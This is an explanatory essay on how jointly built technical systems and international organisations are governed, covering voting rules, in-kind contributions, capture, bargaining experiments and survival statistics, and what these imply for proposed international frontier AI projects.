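# The track record of jointly built technical systems, and what it implies for AI

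## What it means to build a technical system jointly

In a joint project, several independent parties build or maintain one technical system and share decisions about it. The parties may be governments, companies, universities or volunteers, and the system may be a particle accelerator, a rule for exchanging data between computers or a register of stolen passports. Parties usually work together because none of them can afford the system alone, or because it works only if everybody takes part. In *America and the International Future of Science*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences describes both situations in research, where some instruments take decades of planning and billions of dollars, and some climate sensors have to run all over the world.

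Some joint projects have worked for decades. Others produced nothing, or produced something that served one member at the expense of the rest. Governance, meaning the rules by which members decide, pay and hold one another to account, may partly explain why some projects kept working while others failed or fell under one party's control. But there are other possible explanations. A project can fail despite good governance because the machine was too hard to build, or survive despite bad governance because its members had no alternative.

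People now ask this about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because governments have begun to act together on it. On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, with the European Commission, launched a venture that pools public computing capacity and private investment in a new research laboratory, according to the French presidency's statement *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and the planned start in the second quarter of 2027. Ten weeks earlier, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the Commission had called for mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of a new international body to verify compliance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier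 AI control call*). The United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India did not sign the call, and neither did France, one of the laboratory's founders.

People who make such plans often cite a precedent. The mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos urged scientists to build an institutional response to AI in a guest post titled *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (2026). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars draw on CERN and on the bodies that govern civil aviation and assess climate science. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) adds a satellite organisation. Whether any of these precedents applies to AI depends first on what the organisation's members were building.

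### Three things people build jointly

Some joint projects produce a facility or machine. CERN is a laboratory whose member states jointly fund particle accelerators. ITER is a fusion reactor that the European Union and six other partners are building in southern France. Facilities need most of their money before they produce any results. They also occupy a fixed site, usually in one country, though CERN's largest collider lies under both France and Switzerland. Their parts have to fit together, so one late component can hold up all the others.

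A standard is a published specification that lets separately made products work together. The internet protocols, for example, let any two computers exchange data, whoever made them. Writing a standard costs much less than building a reactor, but it is hard to get others to adopt it and to get permission from everyone who owns a piece of the technology. Simcoe (2013), in *Governing the Anticommons*, compares this problem with the management of shared natural resources, which the political economist Elinor Ostrom studied. Users of a shared resource tend to consume too much of it, whereas owners of a shared technology platform tend to exclude one another too much. Simcoe treats these as mirror-image problems that call for similar institutions, and uses Ostrom's eight principles for managing common resources to explain how standards bodies work and to address their disputes over intellectual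 property.

Members may also maintain software or data together. Programmers from many rival companies maintain the source code of Linux, an operating-system core. The Schengen Information System is a database through which European police and border guards share alerts on wanted people and stolen objects. Software like Linux is free to copy, but people willing to repair it year after year are scarce. Members that share police data must restrict who sees it, and one careless office can fill it with errors that affect everyone.

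The bodies that run these projects also differ. States create intergovernmental organisations, such as CERN, by treaty and are their members. In multistakeholder bodies, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's protocols, companies, engineers, civil society and sometimes governments take part in decisions. A joint AI project might combine a data centre that needs a site, a trained model that anyone with access could copy, and safety tests that outsiders would have to adopt.

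### The choices that governance consists of

Members have to settle who votes and how. Under one member, one vote, the smallest country counts for as much as the largest, and CERN's council works this way. Weighted voting gives members unequal shares, usually according to payment or use. The threshold then matters as much as the shares. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), for instance, proposes 52% of the votes for the United States. With a simple majority the United States would decide alone; with the two-thirds majority that the proposal reserves for major decisions, it would have to find almost 15 percentage points elsewhere. (The proposal adds that two-thirds of the founding members must agree.)

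Many technical bodies decide by consensus instead of counting votes. Consensus requires broad agreement and a response to objections, but not always unanimity. A chair may declare consensus over a lone objector once the group has heard and answered the objection. This protects small participants, but it also lets a patient opponent stall. Formal rules can differ from practice. For example, CERN's council needs only a simple majority for most decisions, but its members try to reach unanimity.

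Partners may contribute cash or make in-kind contributions of finished components or work. CERN uses both. The laboratory's budget pays for the accelerators, while research institutes build most of the experiments in kind, sometimes with a common cash fund for joint purchases (Wells, 2022, *Organization and governance of the large LHC experimental collaborations*). Governments like to contribute in kind because the money is spent at home and their own engineers gain expertise, but this leaves the project office with less cash to fix problems.

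When members contribute components instead of cash, somebody also has to decide what each component is worth. At the European Spallation Source, a neutron research centre in Sweden, a committee reviews every in-kind package, and the council credits its value to the member state only after staff have verified the finished work. Graber-Soudry, Weissbach and Jensen (2025) report that valuation still caused significant accounting problems, and that the centre brought in outside advisers before it aligned its treatment of in-kind and cash contributions. Valuing components in advance can also distort the record of costs. Suppose members agree to credit a country with €10 million for a magnet that ends up costing it €14 million. The extra €4 million appears in the country's national budget, and the joint accounts show no overrun.

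Under fair return, also known as *juste retour*, a country's firms get contracts roughly in proportion to what the country pays, so a country that supplies a fifth of the budget expects its firms to get about a fifth of the contracts. This helps ministers defend the project at home. But work may go to a more expensive or weaker bidder, or managers may split one component among several firms to keep the shares in proportion.

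A design authority is the person or office with the right to decide how the parts of a system fit together and to overrule the partners who build them. If one country's pump shakes another country's pipe loose, an engineer with that right can order one of them to change its part. Without a design authority, the two countries' ministries have to negotiate. The engineer has less leverage when partners contribute in kind, supplying parts instead of money, because the central office doesn't pay them and so can't withhold payment.

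Joint projects also differ in who may leave and what they lose by leaving. Exit terms affect bargaining even when nobody leaves, because a member with a good alternative can threaten to go, while a member without one has to put up with a great deal. Leaving is easy in open-source software, where dissatisfied programmers can copy the code and carry on separately, which engineers call forking. A country that leaves a half-finished reactor project loses what it has already spent, and the other members have to pay for the rest.

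The host country gains jobs and contracts. It also gains physical control, because its courts, police and visa officers have power over the site, and partners may want protection against this. Forethought's proposal would put half the data centres in the United States and give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches, in case the host tried to take over.

The last element is an outside check on safety. It matters most for safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill people or cause comparable harm. Members who have spent years on such a system all have reasons to declare it ready. An outside inspector can correct for that only with enough expertise, enough access to the system, and some power to delay its use. The leaders who signed the September call asked for the first two when they called for qualified external experts with enough access to judge the risks.

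### Capture, influence, leadership and delay

Capture occurs when one party or group steers a shared body to its own benefit and against the body's stated purpose, using the body's own procedures or its dependence on that party. The idea comes from the study of government regulators. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define regulatory capture as a process, or its result, that repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They argue that anyone who alleges capture should show three things: a model of the public interest that critics could refute, a shift in policy away from the public interest and towards the special interest, and deliberate action by the special interest that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

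An industry's profit from a rule does not prove that the industry captured the regulator, because drift, error, coincidence or a sound rule could each produce the same profit. Carpenter and Moss give an example of how easily scholars forget this. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president and advised him not to seek repeal of the law behind the federal railroad commission, arguing that the commission could be made useful to the railroads. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, although it records only one man's prediction.

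For a joint project, the stated purpose takes the place of the public interest, and a member, supplier or group of users takes the place of the industry. In the online publication ProMarket, Carpenter suggests a similar step for regulators, which is to look for the public interest in the statutes that legislators have passed. A treaty or charter gives outsiders a definite standard for judging conduct. The standard is imperfect, because a dominant party that wrote the charter to suit itself can meet it by obeying the charter exactly. Carpenter and Moss concede that requiring intent will also miss some real cases.

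Carpenter and Moss call regulatory capture strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement, and weak when regulation still does more good than harm despite the special interest's influence. For a joint project, the comparison is with what its members would have had on their own.

In an invented example, six coastal countries operate a network of storm-warning buoys under a treaty that promises all six equally good warnings. A buoy manufacturer employs most of the engineers on the technical committee. The manufacturer captures the committee through these engineers, who tighten the approval test over three revisions until only their employer's buoys pass, though rival buoys measure just as well. Prices double, the two poorest countries stop replacing broken buoys, and their warnings get worse.

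Suppose instead that the same engineers argue for their employer's data format, and the committee tests it against two others and finds it the fastest. The manufacturer profits here too, but all six countries get faster warnings. This is influence, and a technical body could hardly function without it, because the people who know most about buoys tend to work for firms that make them.

Leadership by the largest payer is a different case. One country pays 40% of the budget, holds 40% of the votes as the treaty provides, and appoints the chief engineer, who picks one satellite link when the other five countries prefer another. Those five accepted the terms when they signed, and the warnings still reach every coast equally well. Leadership would become capture if the leading country used its position to cluster the buoys off its own ports.

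Finally, ministers quarrel for two years over which city should house the network's computers. Storms arrive without warning in the meantime and every country loses, so this is only delay. It would be worse if one country prolonged the quarrel on purpose so that its weather service could keep selling forecasts to the other five. The two quarrels might look identical from outside, and to tell them apart, an investigator would need minutes showing who objected, when and on what grounds.

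### Five measures of success

"Success" can mean at least five things, and a project may do well on one and badly on another.

The simplest measure of success is whether the project delivered the system at all. Another is whether it did so on budget and on time, which auditors judge against the baseline, meaning the approved scope, cost and schedule. If members approve a new baseline halfway through, a project five years late by its original plan can be judged on time against the new one.

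Whether people use a system is a separate question from whether it was delivered. For a standard, the evidence of use is the number of products that follow it, and for a facility it is the demand from researchers. When the law requires officials to use a database, a high number of searches is weak evidence of its worth.

Whether the system survives depends on money and people long after it opens. A facility costs money from its first design studies to its dismantling, and the OECD's *Very Large Research Infrastructures* compares decision-makers' perceptions of such facilities with the actual costs that follow construction. Survival is also an imperfect measure of success, because a committee can keep meeting after everyone has stopped using its work, and a satellite retired on schedule has not failed.

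The hardest measure is whether the project has kept to its purpose. It isn't a failure if members openly change the purpose by the procedure in their charter. The problem is a change in practice without a change to the charter. Capture can cause this, but officials can also drift into new uses without any one party directing them.

Three invented projects show how far the measures can come apart. One is the buoy network, in a version that nobody captured.

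| Measure | Storm-warning buoys | Common plug for electric cars | Missing-persons database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered at all | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| On cost and time | No: four years late, at twice the cost | Yes | Yes |
| Used | Yes, by forecasters in all six countries | No: carmakers kept their own plugs | Yes, by police every day |
| Still alive | Yes, after twenty years | In name: the committee still meets | Yes |
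| True to purpose | Yes | No: drivers still need several adapters | No: police mostly use it to trace debtors |

An auditor who looked only at budgets and schedules would rank the buoys last, though most coastal residents would rank them first. How much the four-year delay matters depends on what happens in the meantime. Storms will be much the same when the buoys arrive, but if a laboratory finishes an AI model four years late, its rivals will have built better ones long before.

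## What economic models and laboratory experiments predict

### How many votes to require

A group that lets a few members decide can act quickly, but it will sometimes act against the rest. Requiring everyone's consent prevents this, but may stop the group from acting at all. Buchanan and Tullock modeled this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) by asking which voting rule a member would choose before knowing which side of future votes it will be on.

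Every rule has two costs for that member. The external cost is the harm it expects from decisions that others take against its interests. This cost falls as the required number of votes rises, and reaches zero under unanimity, because the member can then block anything that would hurt it. The decision cost is the time and effort of reaching agreement, plus the value of good bargains that the group never strikes. It rises with the required number of votes, slowly at first and then steeply. Under a simple majority, the others can replace a member who asks too much, but under unanimity they need every vote, so a member can gain by holding out.

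Suppose seven countries run a laboratory together. Each proposal passes with exactly the votes it needs, all countries are equally likely to be on the losing side, and each country on that side loses €14 million. If four votes are enough, three countries lose, so each country's expected loss is three sevenths of €14 million, or €6 million. The decision costs below are illustrative, but they have the shape Buchanan and Tullock describe. All figures are in millions of euros per country.

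| Votes needed | Expected loss from hostile decisions | Cost of reaching agreement | Total | Total if each loser loses €70 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 60 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 50.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 41 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| 5 | 4 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 23.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 17 |
| 7 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Requiring five votes out of seven is the cheapest rule when outvoted members lose €14 million, but unanimity is cheapest when they lose €70 million, even though agreement is equally hard to reach in both cases. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock conclude that one body should use different rules for different kinds of decision, and require near-unanimity where a vote could take away members' established rights.

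A voting rule must also make joining better for a country than working alone. If working alone would cost a country €20 million in the high-stakes case, it would join under a six-vote rule or under unanimity, but not under a five-vote rule. The model's weakest assumption is that members do not know which side they will be on, because the host or largest payer of a joint project can usually predict this.

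*An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent* (Hoffer and Niederjohn, 2025) tested whether people choose rules in this way. Seventeen groups of five each picked a point on a grid nine times. Participants lost more money the farther the point was from their own ideal, and the group paid a fee for every vote it collected. Before each round, the group chose how many votes it would need. When distance cost little and votes cost a lot, participants wanted to require 2.18 votes on average. When distance cost a lot and votes cost little, they wanted to require 3.66. No group chose to require a unanimous vote.

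The direction of the result fits the model, but the experimenters set the price of a vote, so the result cannot show that agreement is costly. Showing that requires an experiment where the cost comes from how people bargain. In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (2013), Miller and Vanberg had 48 Oxford students divide £20 in groups of three, with the sum shrinking by 10% after each failed round. Under majority rule 87% of first proposals passed, and under unanimity 70% did. Part of the gap arose because students rejected similar offers more often under unanimity. Students offered about 30% of the money, roughly what theory said waiting was worth, refused 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% under majority rule.

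Unanimity also provided the protection that Buchanan and Tullock expected. Nearly all proposals under unanimity gave each student at least 30%, while more than three quarters of proposals in the last ten periods under majority rule gave one student nothing.

*Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014), a follow-up with 101 students, compared groups of three and seven. In groups of three, 88% of first proposals passed under majority rule and 74% under unanimity. In groups of seven, 75% and 67% passed. Larger groups and unanimity both slowed agreement. Buchanan and Tullock had conjectured that the gap between the rules would widen with group size, but it did not. The tougher voting seen in the earlier experiment did not reappear as a general pattern either. In groups of seven under unanimity, students accepted 91% of the offers they received. But if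 six people each accept 91% of the time, independently of one another, all six accept only 57% of the time, so a large group can fail to agree even when each member accepts most offers.

### When a committee should wait

In Miller and Vanberg's experiments, delay only reduces the money available, whereas engineers who wait may get a better design. Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2010) models a standards committee in which delay can have both effects.

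Each member sponsors one proposal for the standard. At the start of every period, each member pays a cost to take part and draws a new version of its proposal at random, keeping it only if it beats the old one. The best proposal therefore improves over time. The member with the best proposal then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which may include a concession to the others, and the committee adopts the proposal only if everyone accepts. Otherwise they meet again next period, and they value later benefits less.

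Everyone gains from a better standard, but the winning sponsor also gains a private benefit, such as licence fees or a head start in production. If the sponsor gives up €1 as a concession to another member, that member gains only a fraction of it, which Simcoe writes as γ (gamma). In equilibrium, the committee adopts the first proposal that meets a quality threshold. Some waiting is worthwhile, so the question is whether the threshold is too high.

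For example, firms A and B each sponsor a design, and A's is better today. If they adopt it now, each firm gains €10 million, and A gains a further €6 million because its factories already make the part. If they wait, the improvement will not quite cover the cost of delay, and each firm can expect €9 million plus an even chance of the €6 million, or €12 million in all. Adopting now is worth €26 million to the two firms together, compared with €24 million for waiting. But B prefers to wait because it expects €12 million later instead of €10 million now.

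If A can pay B €2 million in cash, the two firms agree at once, because A keeps €14 million, more than it would get by waiting. But standards bodies often restrict cash payments, partly because they fear antitrust suits. A may have to offer a technical compromise or a cheap licence instead. If B gains only a third of what A gives up, A has to give up €6 million to deliver €2 million. That leaves A with €10 million, so A would rather wait too, and the two firms lose €2 million between them.

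Without the private benefit, B would compare €10 million today with €9 million later and accept immediately, even if concessions were inefficient. Delay is wasteful only when winning brings a private benefit and the winner cannot properly compensate the losers.

Simcoe shows that the waste shrinks as the committee grows, because each member has less hope of winning. If ten firms each had an equal chance of the €6 million, waiting would be worth €9.6 million to each of them, and all nine losers would accept today's design. In laboratory experiments, however, larger groups agree less often. One reason for the difference is that Simcoe's members receive a single final offer and cannot haggle over it. He also notes that large committees often split into a few coalitions of similar strength, so a committee of sixty might behave like a committee of three.

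The model also treats consensus as unanimity, which overstates the power of a lone objector in bodies where the chair can overrule that person. Simcoe later tested the model's predictions on a decade of internet standards.

*Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which 288 students in San Diego played the same kind of bargaining game. Groups of three could divide $24 at once or wait. After each round without agreement, there was a one-in-five chance that the game would end with nothing for anyone. If it continued, the sum was equally likely to be $24 or a larger amount, $48 in some sessions and $96 in others. After allowing for the risk, holding out for $48 was worth $32 on average, so a sensible group would refuse the first $24.

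When the larger sum was $48, groups passed up the small sum 80% of the time under unanimity and 54% of the time under majority rule. When the larger sum was $96, they did so 95% and 73% of the time. Under majority rule, a student who is offered a share of $24 has a reason to take it, because the next majority may leave that student out. Under unanimity nobody can be left out, so everyone can wait without that risk. Proposers sometimes tried to divide the small sum anyway, and in the $96 sessions under unanimity, a single vote blocked 74% of the failed proposals to divide it.

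When Agranov and colleagues kept the sum fixed at $24, unanimity again produced more disagreement, 26% against 10%. So unanimity hurts when delay gains nothing and helps when members are waiting for something better. But these students were dividing cash, which makes it easy for members to compensate one another. In Simcoe's model, unanimous committees wait for the right length of time when compensation is easy.

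### Too little use and too little investment

After members agree on a standard, they still have to get people to use it. Simcoe compares shared platforms with the shared resources that Elinor Ostrom studied. Because each extra user usually makes a platform more valuable to everyone else, he worries about owners who shut users out.

Patent owners can discourage adoption of a standard without intending to. Suppose 100 manufacturers might adopt one, and each additional €1,000 in total licence fees drives one manufacturer away. A single owner of all the patents would earn most by charging €50,000, and 50 manufacturers would adopt. If four firms own one essential patent each and set their fees separately, each will charge €20,000, for a total of €80,000, and only 20 manufacturers will adopt. Together the four owners earn €1.6 million, compared with €2.5 million for a single owner. This happens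 because each owner ignores the sales that the other three lose when it raises its fee.

Simcoe carries over almost unchanged the four of Ostrom's eight principles that concern organisation: rules should fit local conditions, the people who live under them should be able to help change them, governments should leave the group free to govern itself, and large systems should work in layers. The other four need more adjustment. They cover clear boundaries, monitors who answer to users, penalties that increase with the offence, and cheap ways to settle disputes. When a fishing village bans a cheat, it also leaves more fish for everyone else, but a standards body that bans a firm shrinks its network, so such bodies rarely use their strongest penalty.

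Simcoe finds that standards bodies mostly follow the principles adapted from Ostrom's work and that patent licensing is the weak spot. Many bodies ask only that owners license on "reasonable" terms, without defining the word. Simcoe and two colleagues found that patents declared to standards bodies were five to seven times more likely to end up in court than similar patents. Ostrom drew her principles from resources that communities had managed successfully for a long time. A standards body's resemblance to those successful cases is weaker evidence than a comparison with bodies that failed.

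Firms can also invest too little in platforms. Simcoe cites a study of an early Ethernet standard in which only 71 of the 245 firms that made compatible products came to committee meetings. One remedy is to rely on large firms, which gain enough from a better platform to pay for it themselves. Another is to let firms try to get their own technology into the standard. This encourages them to send engineers, but it also creates the private benefit that makes committees wait too long.

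### Counting interfaces

When partners each build part of a machine, any two whose parts touch need to agree on how those parts fit. With *n* partners, this can require up to n(n−1)/2 agreements, which is 3 for three partners, 21 for seven and 66 for twelve. Real machines need fewer because many of their parts never touch. But one agreement can also force a change in another. If a pump gets heavier, its support has to change, and the maker of the support may then have to renegotiate with the maker of the floor.

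With a central design authority, each partner settles its part with one office, so seven partners need seven agreements instead of 21. An eighth partner would add one agreement, compared with seven if the partners negotiated in pairs. Suppose each agreement costs €1 million and the office costs €5 million to run. Four partners would spend €6 million negotiating in pairs and €9 million with the office, so they would do better without it. Five partners would spend €10 million either way. Seven would save €9 million with the office, and twelve would save €49 million.

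Letting one office decide for all the partners minimizes what Buchanan and Tullock call decision costs, because the partners no longer have to bargain. But Buchanan and Tullock also observe that no member would rationally hand over important decisions if it feared the result. A partner might let the office choose the diameter of a pipe but not which country makes it. The reduction in bargaining therefore depends on whether the partners can separate engineering choices from the division of work, which they often cannot do under fair return.

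### Why a small group can capture a large one

The standard theory of capture starts from unequal incentives. Mancur Olson explained in the 1960s why small groups with large individual stakes organise more easily than large groups with small ones, and George Stigler applied similar reasoning to regulated industries in 1971.

In a simple example, a committee sets a safety test for 200 firms. One firm proposes a change that would earn it €10 million a year and cost each of the other 199 firms €60,000, nearly €12 million in total. Sending an engineer to the meetings costs €100,000 a year. The firm that gains can send ten engineers and still make €9 million. None of the others has a reason to send even one. They could hire an engineer together for about €500 each, but each would prefer the rest to pay.

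Changing the voting rule does not help firms that stay away. In Buchanan and Tullock's model, unanimity removes external costs because everyone affected takes part in the decision. In this committee, one firm could still win a unanimous vote of those present. The theory therefore predicts more capture where the work is technical, meetings are frequent and there are many small losers. It predicts less where a few large losers can afford to attend, or where members can easily leave and start a rival body.

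The theory identifies a motive and an opportunity but doesn't prove that firms acted on them. Large firms also dominate committees when they are paying for work that benefits everyone, so attendance lists alone can't distinguish the two cases. Carpenter and Moss's tests therefore require evidence of a shift away from the public interest and of deliberate action behind it.

### Getting members to pay

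Partners who agree on what to build may still try to let others pay for it. Economists study this with a game in which every €1 a player puts into a common fund returns, say, €0.40 to each player, including those who paid nothing. Four players start with €20 each. If nobody pays, they all keep €20. If everyone pays in full, each ends with €32. But if one player pays nothing while the other three pay in full, that player ends with €44 and the other three end with €24 each.

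In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) let players create an institution that forces its members to contribute. Players did form such institutions, which raised both cooperation and the group's earnings, though not every attempt succeeded. In a later version for ten players, *Public-Goods Games with Endogenous Institution-Formation*, members can dissolve the institution before it takes effect. If they keep it, all members must contribute, while outsiders choose how much to give.

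The result depended heavily on groups being small. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) found that institutions almost never formed once groups grew from four players to eight or twelve. One possible reason is that, with the €0.40 return above, three paying members are enough to make the institution worthwhile for those three, whether the group has four players or ten. In a group of ten, seven players could hope to be outsiders. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, also found that few players joined a coalition that required its members to do everything that would benefit them jointly.

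Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) gave students in groups of six €40 each and ten rounds in which to pay €120 into a shared account. If a group fell short, its members lost whatever they had kept with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%. At a 90% risk, a player who paid a fair share of €20 in a group that succeeded would keep €20, while a player who paid nothing in a group that failed would keep €4 on average, so paying was clearly better if the others paid too. Even so, only five of ten groups reached the target at that risk, although every player knew the target, the deadline and the odds, which partners in a real project seldom do. One of ten groups reached it at a 50% risk, and none did at 10%.

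### What short experiments leave out

Miller and Vanberg concede that their game was artificial, since students could bargain only by voting no. Their sessions lasted about an hour, and the experimenters regrouped the players before each game, so nobody could build a reputation. Delegates to a treaty body, by contrast, may meet for decades, and they can repay a concession on one issue with a vote on another, which makes compensation easier than in a single bargain. But they may also resist a harmless concession because it would set a precedent.

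The percentages from these experiments are not forecasts for an international council. Each student had one vote and the same chance of making a proposal, while treaty bodies have hosts, large payers and members who could manage alone. The students decided only for themselves, but a delegate may need approval from a ministry, a cabinet and a parliament. The biggest difference is in the stakes, since students in the first Oxford experiment earned £10.30 on average and governments may have billions at risk. Higher stakes might make governments bargain harder or take more care to avoid a breakdown, and the experiments don't show which.

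Experiments let researchers set the rules. Miller and Vanberg decided which groups needed unanimity, so the rule itself caused the difference in delay. States choose their own rules, and they may insist on unanimity where they already expect trouble, which would make unanimity look slower in historical records than it is.

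## How often international organisations and joint projects survive and deliver

Political scientists have tracked what became of the organisations that states founded over the past two centuries. Their data are good evidence on survival but poor evidence on delivery, because it is much easier to find out whether an organisation still meets than whether it ever built what its members wanted.

### How many have ended

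Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of international organizations* (2018) found that 218 (39%) of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 had ended by 2015. All 561 had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. The study left out bodies that other organisations had set up. Most of the list came from the Correlates of War project, a dataset widely used in international relations research.

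Members formally dissolved 58 of these organisations, and another 48 became inactive without a decision to close them. She treated an organisation as having ended after ten years without activity. Successors took over some or all of the work of 61, and 40 merged with or joined another organisation. Only four ended because their treaties expired.

The death rate depends heavily on whether researchers count successions and mergers as deaths. ELDO, a European organisation for building rockets, merged with its sister body for space research in 1975 to form the European Space Agency. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts both as dead. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, treat such cases as development, and find that only 140 of 534 organisations, or 26%, have died. If we exclude successions and mergers from Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's count of deaths, 117 of 561 organisations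 have died, or 21%. The choice matters especially for technical projects, because she found that technical organisations were more likely than others to end through succession or merger.

An organisation may also end because it has finished its work. The International Refugee Organization had nearly 2,900 international staff in 1949, and its members dissolved it in 1952. Dijkstra and Debre attribute its closure mainly to a shrinking need for its work.

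The organisations that ended had lasted 23 years on average, and 47 of them lasted less than a decade. This average excludes organisations that still exist, so it understates how long a new one is likely to last. Eleven of the 24 organisations that states founded before 1900 were still operating in 2015, including the International Telecommunication Union, founded in 1865. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) accounted for the survivors in a sample of 150 organisations and estimated a median life of about 65 years.

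### War, age and size

International organisations end in waves. Of those in existence at the time, 25% ended in the 1930s, 29% in the 1940s, about 5% in the 1980s and 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used a proportional hazards model to separate the effects of different features. The model estimates how much each feature raises or lowers an organisation's risk of ending at a given time, if it has lasted until then. Technical and scientific organisations had a risk about 40% lower than otherwise similar economic ones. When she counted successions and mergers as survival, the risk was about 53% lower. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) reports almost the same figure from a similar model of 485 organisations. Both studies draw on the Correlates of War list, so they are not independent.

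Her model also gives European organisations about seven times the risk of ending that global ones have. That estimate compares organisations with the same membership rules, but a regional organisation by definition does not admit every state. In the raw data, 28% of global organisations and 41% of regional ones had ended, a much smaller difference.

The First World War shows the technical advantage more directly. Of the 47 organisations that existed in 1914, 16 had ended by 1929, but only two of the 19 technical ones had. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests this is because postal rules and units of measurement have little effect on the balance of power, and because a common standard is expensive to abandon once states have adopted it. The advantage disappeared during the Great Depression, when 29% of technical organisations and 24% of the others ended. She thinks the likely explanation is a lack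 of money. It disappeared again between 1956 and 1967, when several technical organisations that joined colonial powers with their former colonies ended.

A second paper by Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, *What kills international organisations?* (2020), compared a violent decade with a calmer one. She scored organisations' centralisation from 0 to 3, according to whether they could settle disputes, monitor their members and enforce their rules.

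| | 1939–49: survived | 1939–49: ended | 1968–78: survived | 1968–78: ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 45 | 19 | 161 | 16 |
| Technical organisations among them | 21 | 4 | 49 | 3 |
| Average number of members | 23.0 | 20.2 | 28.4 | 8.1 |
| Average centralisation score | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.56 |

Her two papers differ on how much a large membership protects an organisation. In the first, she finds that it is one of the strongest protections. Ten extra members are associated with a risk of ending that is about 27% lower, and the organisations that survived the First World War had twice as many members on average as those that did not. In the second, she concludes that the upheaval of the Second World War may have partly cancelled this protection. The average memberships of survivors and non-survivors were close in that decade, but 40% of organisations with fewer than ten members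 ended, compared with 15% of those with more than twenty, so size still seems to have helped.

The first estimate has a further problem because it uses the number of members an organisation had when it ended or, if it survived, in 2015. Successful organisations attract members, and old ones have had more time to do so. As she acknowledges, some of the apparent protective effect of size must therefore reflect organisations gaining members because they survived. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas reduced this problem by using the previous year's membership, and still found that larger organisations died less often. Debre and Dijkstra found no significant effect of size, but their sample contained only 36 deaths.

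Comparing the two decades, she concludes that neither centralisation nor a broad mandate made a significant difference to survival in either. The organisations that ended in 1939–49 were slightly more centralised than the survivors. This gives little support to the summary of her second paper, which lists weak central structures among the things that make organisations vulnerable.

The evidence on age is more consistent. Organisations are most likely to end in their first three decades, and the risk levels off at around fifty years. From 1939 to 1949, 55% of organisations less than ten years old ended, about twice the overall rate. The First World War is an exception, as the organisations that survived it were about the same age as those that ended.

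The samples include many technical organisations, 25 of 64 in the first period and 52 of 177 in the second, but few of them ended. Only four ended in 1939–49, so one more would have raised the technical death rate from 16% to 20%. The category is also broad, covering both a secretariat that publishes road signs and a laboratory that has to build a machine.

### Flexible rules, staff and money

Debre and Dijkstra found that clauses letting members leave, amend the treaty or interpret it loosely had no detectable effect on an international organisation's survival. This was true of any of the three kinds of clause, although negotiators often argue over them at length and they might be expected to help an organisation through a crisis. The finding comes from the founding treaties of 150 organisations, a random sample plus a few prominent bodies such as the United Nations. By 2014, 89 of the organisations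 were alive, 36 had died, 16 had been succeeded by a new organisation and nine had joined an existing one.

Exit clauses may still help. As with unanimity, states may insist on them where they already expect trouble, which could hide any benefit.

Organisations that allowed majority voting had a higher risk of death in their early years than those that decided by consensus, and a lower risk later. Of the sixty organisations in the sample that allowed it, twelve died, after 15 years on average. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that members need time to form stable coalitions. An outvoted member may also find it easiest to leave while it has little invested, which would fit the fear of being outvoted in Buchanan and Tullock's model.

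The strongest result is that organisations with more than 50 permanent staff had a risk of death 77% to 90% lower than smaller ones, depending on the model. These estimates are imprecise. In the model that covers the whole period since 1815, the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 20% to 93%. Only four large organisations in the sample died, and three of those deaths followed the rearmament of Germany, the Second World War or the end of the Cold War.

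Gaps in the records may exaggerate the effect of staff size on survival. Debre and Dijkstra found exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the other 50 had failed. They classed an organisation as small if the literature gave no sign of a sizeable secretariat, so a forgotten organisation with 80 employees could have been counted as a small one that died. Governments may also pay for large staffs in the organisations they already intend to keep. Debre and Dijkstra leave open whether large staffs help organisations survive or the causation runs the other way.

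*Who gets to live forever?*, a summary on the European Commission's research portal CORDIS, describes their wider research project, which added about 140 interviews with policymakers. The project again linked staff to organisations' survival and found little evidence that flexibility helps. The interviews also suggested that staff need capable leaders and allies outside the organisation.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni treats shocks as a leading immediate cause of organisations' deaths, but Debre and Dijkstra found no significant effect from wars between members, economic decline or shifts in power. They disagree partly because they measured different things. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni compared death rates across whole periods of upheaval, which would better capture a world war that cut off funds and travel for everyone. Debre and Dijkstra looked year by year at the members of each organisation.

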